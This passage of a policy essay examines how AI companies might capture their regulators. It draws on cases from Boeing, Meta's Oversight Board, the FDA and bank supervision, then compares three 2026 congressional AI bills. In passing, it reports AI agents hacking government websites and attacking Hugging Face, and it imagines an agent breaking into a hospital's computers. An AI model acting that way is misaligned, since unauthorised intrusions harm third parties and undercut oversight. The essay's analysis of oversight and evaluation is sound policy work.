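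OpenAI hasn't cut METR off, which was the researchers' main fear. Later in October, OpenAI disclosed a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt's former employer, had worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The day before Anthropic announced its own arrangement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private and publish promptly. Private interviews would help, but only if employees know in advance what they may say.

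### Boeing's inspectors and Meta's judges

Boeing is the best-known example of a company checking itself on the government's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration has long delegated parts of aircraft certification, and from 2009 it let Boeing select the engineers who would act for the agency while staying on Boeing's payroll. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from one sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

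Boeing had made that software much more powerful during development, and key officials at the agency didn't know this when they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Investigators for the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the engineers acting for the agency knew about the test, but the investigators found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of these engineers said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

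METR's evaluators are in a better position than Boeing's engineers, since Anthropic doesn't pay them and can't promote them. Accenture's evaluators are somewhere in between. Changes during development are a problem for all of them, because a model can gain abilities after an evaluator first examines it and before its release. A developer should have to tell its evaluators when that happens, and the evaluators should be free to reopen a finding.

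Meta's Oversight Board had much better protection for its budget. In a September 2026 article for Just Security, Suzanne Nossel, who has served on the board, drew lessons from it for AI. Meta created the board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and funded it through a trust, initially with $130 million that the company couldn't take back. The board can overrule Meta on an individual post, but its advice on general policy isn't binding.

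Secure funding didn't guarantee the Oversight Board good information from Facebook. In 2021 the board complained that the company hadn't been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The Wall Street Journal had exposed the programme's scale that September from leaked documents. Secure funding also didn't give the board influence over the company's largest decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its hate speech rules, and the board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily. An AI evaluator with a guaranteed budget could likewise be free to criticise individual tests while the company decides how fast to build the next model.

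### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the American and British testing institutes, and developers don't choose who runs them. That avoids Gujarat's old arrangement, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. But the institutes still depend on the companies for access to models. The institutes' joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 relied on an agreement that Anthropic could have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

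Staff also move between the outside evaluators, the government institutes and the AI companies. Paul Christiano, who ran the centre where METR began, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, its director, announced the results of that joint test and joined Anthropic the following year. There is no sign that she went easy on the company, since the published results included answers that the model's safeguards should have blocked. But a mandatory waiting period before officials join a company they have tested would prevent such doubts. Conrad Stosz, who led the American institute later, went to Transluce, an outside evaluator that has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those ties didn't stop Transluce from revealing in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times.

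Government and private evaluators aren't entirely separate, either. Britain's institute helps fund METR, and METR advises the European Union's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of a model. If METR's methods miss a risk, Anthropic's evaluators and Europe's regulator could easily miss it too. This can happen even if no one has a conflict of interest, and the remedy is to fund more evaluators who use different methods.

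Evaluators funded by the government also face pressure. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, under a president who has called fears about AI a hoax, so its scientists may find it awkward to publish an alarming result about an important American company. They would be better protected if the law set their budget for several years and required them to publish their findings.

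## Which safeguards let companies advise on rules without controlling them?

Protecting the budget of government testers can let officials take the industry's advice without depending on it. Other safeguards deal with meetings, jobs, lawsuits and the division of power between Washington and the states. They block different routes of influence, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Knowledge and money

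Information capture works when officials can't check what a company tells them. The obvious remedy is for the government to employ people who could have built the models themselves, and to give them enough computing power to run their own tests. These employees would still ask companies for advice, but they would notice if a company proposed a benchmark that every model passes.

Most of the evidence comes from regulators in other industries. In 2003 Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues reported that the FDA approved new drugs faster when it had more staff, and that it made little difference whether taxpayers or drug companies paid for the staff. Those findings don't show whether the FDA stayed independent. "Inconsistent Regulators", a 2014 article by Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues, offers more relevant evidence. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same American banks,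 and the federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often. The researchers attributed the states' leniency to concern for local economies and, to some extent, to having fewer resources.

CAISI, the federal testing centre, is also in a weak position. As of June 2026 it had no formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years. By August, Anthropic was earning about that yearly amount every 14 hours. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so the money would fund a lot of testing. But Congress would still have to appropriate it, and a company that disliked the testers could lobby against their budget every year. In her commentary on OpenAI's June plan, Khan adds that with only about five frontier developers, a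 government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

The money could come from a fee on developers. Carpenter's result suggests that fees aren't harmful in themselves, but the terms matter. The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals, including deadlines, with the industry before each renewal. In 2008 Carpenter and two other colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

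Funding a regulator through company fees is worse if the companies can switch to another regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it in 2007, the year before Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America. Congress later abolished the office. A levy for AI testing should therefore be compulsory and fixed by statute, with no rival regulator for a company to move to. However, this would give Congress less control over an agency that did its job badly.

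### Meetings and jobs

A published record of meetings and drafts makes it harder to lobby in secret. The White House office that reviews federal regulations keeps a public log of its meetings with outside groups, and Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee used it to study more than 1,500 regulations. They reported in 2015 that rules were more likely to change during the review when only business groups had lobbied. Businesses may lobby most over rules that are likely to change anyway, so this doesn't prove the meetings caused the changes. The log didn't stop the lobbying, but the researchers couldn't have done the study without it.

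A recent case in AI shows what such a record could reveal. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. In its public framework in June, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block such models. Outsiders could compare the two only because somebody leaked the draft. In a public outline six weeks later, Amodei asked for more, though it's hard to know whether the leak influenced this.

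Congress could require its members to post any bill text that a company sends them. Companies would probably then make their requests by phone, so members would also need to log calls and meetings. Disclosure would make some advice less candid. An engineer should be able to warn an official privately about an unfixed security flaw, but that exception needn't cover requests to change a definition in a bill.

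The case for limiting moves between regulators and companies is less settled. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Agarwal and his colleagues found no similar effect among bank examiners.

A long ban on working for developers after leaving government would also keep scarce experts out of public service, since many of the people able to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or would like to. Some American restrictions of this kind begin at a particular salary, and Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that federal employees' salaries bunch just below it, which suggests that people give up pay to avoid the restrictions. A one-year wait before officials could join a company whose models they had tested, with the government paying part of their salary, would deal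 with the most troubling cases and deter fewer people.

### A third party in the room

Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argued in their 1991 article "Tripartism: Regulatory Capture and Empowerment" that most remedies of this kind also hinder cooperation. They thought regulation works best when the company obeys the spirit of the rule and the regulator forgives honest mistakes. That kind of trust grows when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and have some discretion, but so does capture. Rotating the staff or removing their discretion therefore makes both capture and cooperation harder.

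Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public interest group to the relationship between the regulator and the company, without otherwise changing it. The law would give the group all the information the regulator has, a place in their negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

Suppose a regulator's leniency over a violation would save a company $10 million. The company would then spend up to $10 million to keep the regulator friendly. If an outside group can read the regulator's file, and would discover the deal and enforce the rule itself half the time, leniency is worth only $5 million on average, so the company has less reason to pursue it. Knowing that the group has read the file may also discourage the regulator from being lenient.

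Because the company could capture the group as well, Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the seat must be contestable, meaning that other groups can compete for it and expose the holder if it becomes too lenient. The company would then have to win over every plausible challenger. They also worried that a group could be so zealous that it blocks sensible compromises. Their analysis implied that some capture is desirable, when leniency helps the company a great deal and does the public little harm.

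Contestability would be harder to achieve in AI. Public First gets much of its money from Anthropic, and METR has support from an Anthropic investor. If most of the groups that understand frontier models rely on a small circle of donors, competition among them is a weaker check than it looks. A fixed term would help, as would rotating the seat among groups with different concerns, such as unions and hospital associations. Each group's representatives would need security clearances and have to keep trade secrets, so their supporters couldn't fully check what they were doing.

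The best evidence for giving watchdog groups a role in regulation comes from factories. American workplace safety law lets a workers' representative accompany the government inspector. David Weil found in 1991 that unionised factories got more inspections, closer scrutiny and higher fines than others. But a union's members are the people at risk and they fund it, advantages that an AI watchdog usually lacks.

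Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would put a union representative and a public-interest advocate on each AI company's board. They would learn a lot about the company, but directors normally owe their loyalty to the company, and the seats wouldn't let them into its talks with the regulator. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need Congress to approve their charters, which would encourage them to lobby it. State legislatures once granted bank charters one at a time. After years of scandal over bought charters, New York opened banking in 1838 to anyone who met general conditions.

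The other version makes public officials the third party. Under the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could have opted to receive all non-public information from audits and shared enforcement with the federal government, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Those are two of the three powers Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the third party to have. Attorneys general have lawyers and subpoena power, which few campaign groups have, and a company would have to capture many of them. But they also run for office, so some of them take campaign money.

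### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball doubts that any government agency can keep up with AI, so in 2025 he proposed a system of private governance. A legislature would have a public body license private organisations, which would write standards and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary, but only developers that joined would be protected from tort lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

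This design has no single rule-writer for the industry to capture. A certifier that wrote needlessly burdensome rules to please an incumbent would lose smaller clients to a competitor. One that was too lenient with its clients could lose its licence, and with it their legal protection, so clients have some reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation.

Competition among certifiers should protect entrants quite well, but the easiest way for a certifier to attract developers is to be lenient. Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. In 2011, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third big credit rating agency grew, the other two issued higher and less accurate ratings. The power to revoke a certifier's licence is meant to prevent this. But if one certifier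 covered two of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose both to lawsuits at once, and officials might well hesitate. The industry would then need to influence only the body that issues the licences.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. Under the Act, the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke their licences. The important difference is that developers of the most powerful models couldn't opt out.

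Ball's bargain also gives up liability, a safeguard that works without a regulator and reduces what companies gain by lobbying for weak rules. Suppose a rule leaves a 2 percent chance that a model will cause $1 billion of harm, and another precaution, costing $5 million, would cut that chance to 1 percent. A developer that has to pay for the harm would take the precaution even if the rule didn't require it, because doing so would reduce its damages by $10 million on average. A developer with legal protection wouldn't, so it could save $5 million by lobbying Congress not to make the precaution compulsory. The liable developer would gain nothing from that lobbying because it would buy the precaution anyway.

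That calculation assumes that the developer would pay for all the harm and that victims could prove what caused it. Both assumptions are optimistic for a catastrophe. Under a negligence standard, a court might also treat compliance with a weak rule as good evidence of reasonable care. Ball can fairly reply that juries aren't good at judging AI safety and that unpredictable verdicts could punish careful developers.

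In American law, FDA approval protects companies from some lawsuits but not others. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that makers of medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were largely immune from lawsuits under state law. In 2009 it decided that FDA approval didn't protect a drug maker from a suit over an inadequate warning, partly because such suits uncover hazards that the agency doesn't know about.

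### Minimum or maximum

A rule can weaken without any lobbying if the numbers in it never change. In 1990 Congress set the maximum fine for a serious workplace safety violation at $7,000, where it stayed until 2016. A new law then required yearly adjustments for inflation, and the first raised the maximum to $12,471. The same method would suit a coverage threshold. An agency would propose a new figure every year, and it would take effect unless the legislature voted against it. Companies that prefer the old figure would then have to win a public vote in the legislature, whereas in California the old figure stays unless the legislature acts. But this method would also cause a yearly fight over the number and give unelected officials some power over whom the law covers.

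States can also act when Congress doesn't update a rule, but only if federal law lets them. A federal minimum leaves stricter state laws in place, while a federal maximum replaces them, so a company that weakens a federal maximum weakens the rule in every state. The June draft would have preempted state rules on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet but thought this clause made it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, proposed a sensible test, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

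The case for a maximum is mostly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group's own economist assumed. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most of them don't concern a frontier developer's safety team. Tam's *United States* describes relevant laws in only four states: California, New York, Illinois (yearly audits from 2028), and Connecticut (a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers).

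Supporters of a maximum seldom make the better argument for it, which is that a federal minimum lets an incumbent burden its rivals by persuading just one large state to adopt heavier rules, because no developer can easily avoid doing business in a state like California. A minimum protects against corrosive capture but allows entry-barrier capture, and a maximum does the reverse. Since the evidence so far is mostly of companies weakening AI rules, a minimum looks safer, provided that small developers stay exempt.

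Car emissions rules show a possible compromise. Under the Clean Air Act, California could set stricter standards with federal permission, and other states could adopt California's standards but not write their own, so manufacturers never faced more than two sets of rules. This arrangement worked for decades, though Congress cancelled several of California's permissions in 2025.

Somebody also has to decide which state laws are stricter. Suppose federal law requires a report within 15 days for a long list of incidents, and a state requires one within 72 hours for a shorter list. Neither law is plainly more protective. If a court compares them as a whole, federal law might preempt the state law. If it compares them clause by clause, the shorter deadline stays in force, and companies still face some of the complexity they complain about.

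Even a perfectly drafted minimum wouldn't protect state legislators from pressure. In Utah, a transparency bill cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026 but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the state's AI law, and the state replaced it with a lighter one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

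### The three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that Congress had by December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill from July. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three. A dash in the table means the comparison gives no detail on that point.

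| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New one in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models but no binding safety standards | New one in the Commerce Department, which must approve each advanced model before release | New one in the Commerce Department, which sets safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Funding | $100 million a year for CAISI in the June draft | – | – |
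| Evaluators | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Liability | July text kept generally applicable law, which should include tort law | – | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| State law | Federal minimum | Stronger state laws survive | Federal minimum |

All three regulators would sit in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business and whose secretary answers to the president. None of the bills overrides stronger state laws, which would have been surprising a year earlier. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but Trahan dropped that approach in November.

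The SAFE AI Act would do the most against information capture, because its government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them. It would also need the most public staff, and a shortage would hurt it more than it would hurt the other two. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. That leaves time to hire people, but at the pace of 2026, several new generations of models would appear before the measures began.

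The other two bills also rely on private verifiers, so they have the same problem of competing certifiers. A developer that needs approval under the MONITOR Act would be even keener to find a friendly verifier. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", and he praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside them. Officials can reasonably take good ideas from companies, but Schiff will need to make sure that the verifiers are as independent as he wanted.

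The July FRONTIER Act also included a useful restraint on officials. Its emergency power was to be the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophe, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy. That would leave less room for informal requests that companies dare not refuse. But the same version exempted assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, so a public interest group would have needed a special right to see them.

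The sponsors have published successive outlines and drafts, so anyone can see what changed. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said in November that they were still seeking advice on the text of the SAFE AI Act from "experts and safety leaders". The drafts would be much more informative if the sponsors also listed who advised them and what the advisers asked for.

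### From a company's proposal to a fine

Most companies support a duty to report incidents, but the details can be hard to judge without technical experience. OpenAI's June version arguably left out models still in testing, even though developers give capable agents plenty of freedom in tests before any customer uses them. An official who had run frontier models would probably have known this and objected at once, while most legislative aides would have needed someone to tell them.

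The same gap then appeared in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the attack that prompted it. Haste could explain this as easily as lobbying. A log of meetings and suggested wording would show which it was, and a public interest group at those meetings might have asked who would warn the victim.

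The bill's threshold would need attention soon after it passed. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. On the earlier estimates, newer chips can bring the cost of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from above $100 million to below it, so the same model could fall outside the law as chips improved. New models have no revenue from the previous year, so the newest and most capable ones might not be covered unless regulators counted them as part of an older product. A scheduled review would catch the first problem within a year or two. A federal minimum would let California deal with both sooner.

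Once the law is in force, companies will ask the department what counts as an incident. The officials who answer can greatly narrow the duty to report without changing the statute. A waiting period before officials can join a regulated company matters most here, because few outsiders will notice a lenient answer. Publishing the answers would at least let the company's competitors and critics object.

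Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the developer files a thin report on the fifteenth day. Technical staff with their own computing power could rerun the test and check whether the report made sense. If the department did nothing, a group with the powers Ayres and Braithwaite propose could read the report and go to court. A department that relied on the developer's goodwill for its budget might be slow to seek the fines in Lieu's bill, which reach $2 million a day. The hospital could also sue and demand the developer's internal records, unless the law treated a report filed on time as a defence.

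None of this starts until the developer notices what its agent has done, and OpenAI was slow to notice in July. A government evaluator working inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, might have noticed sooner.
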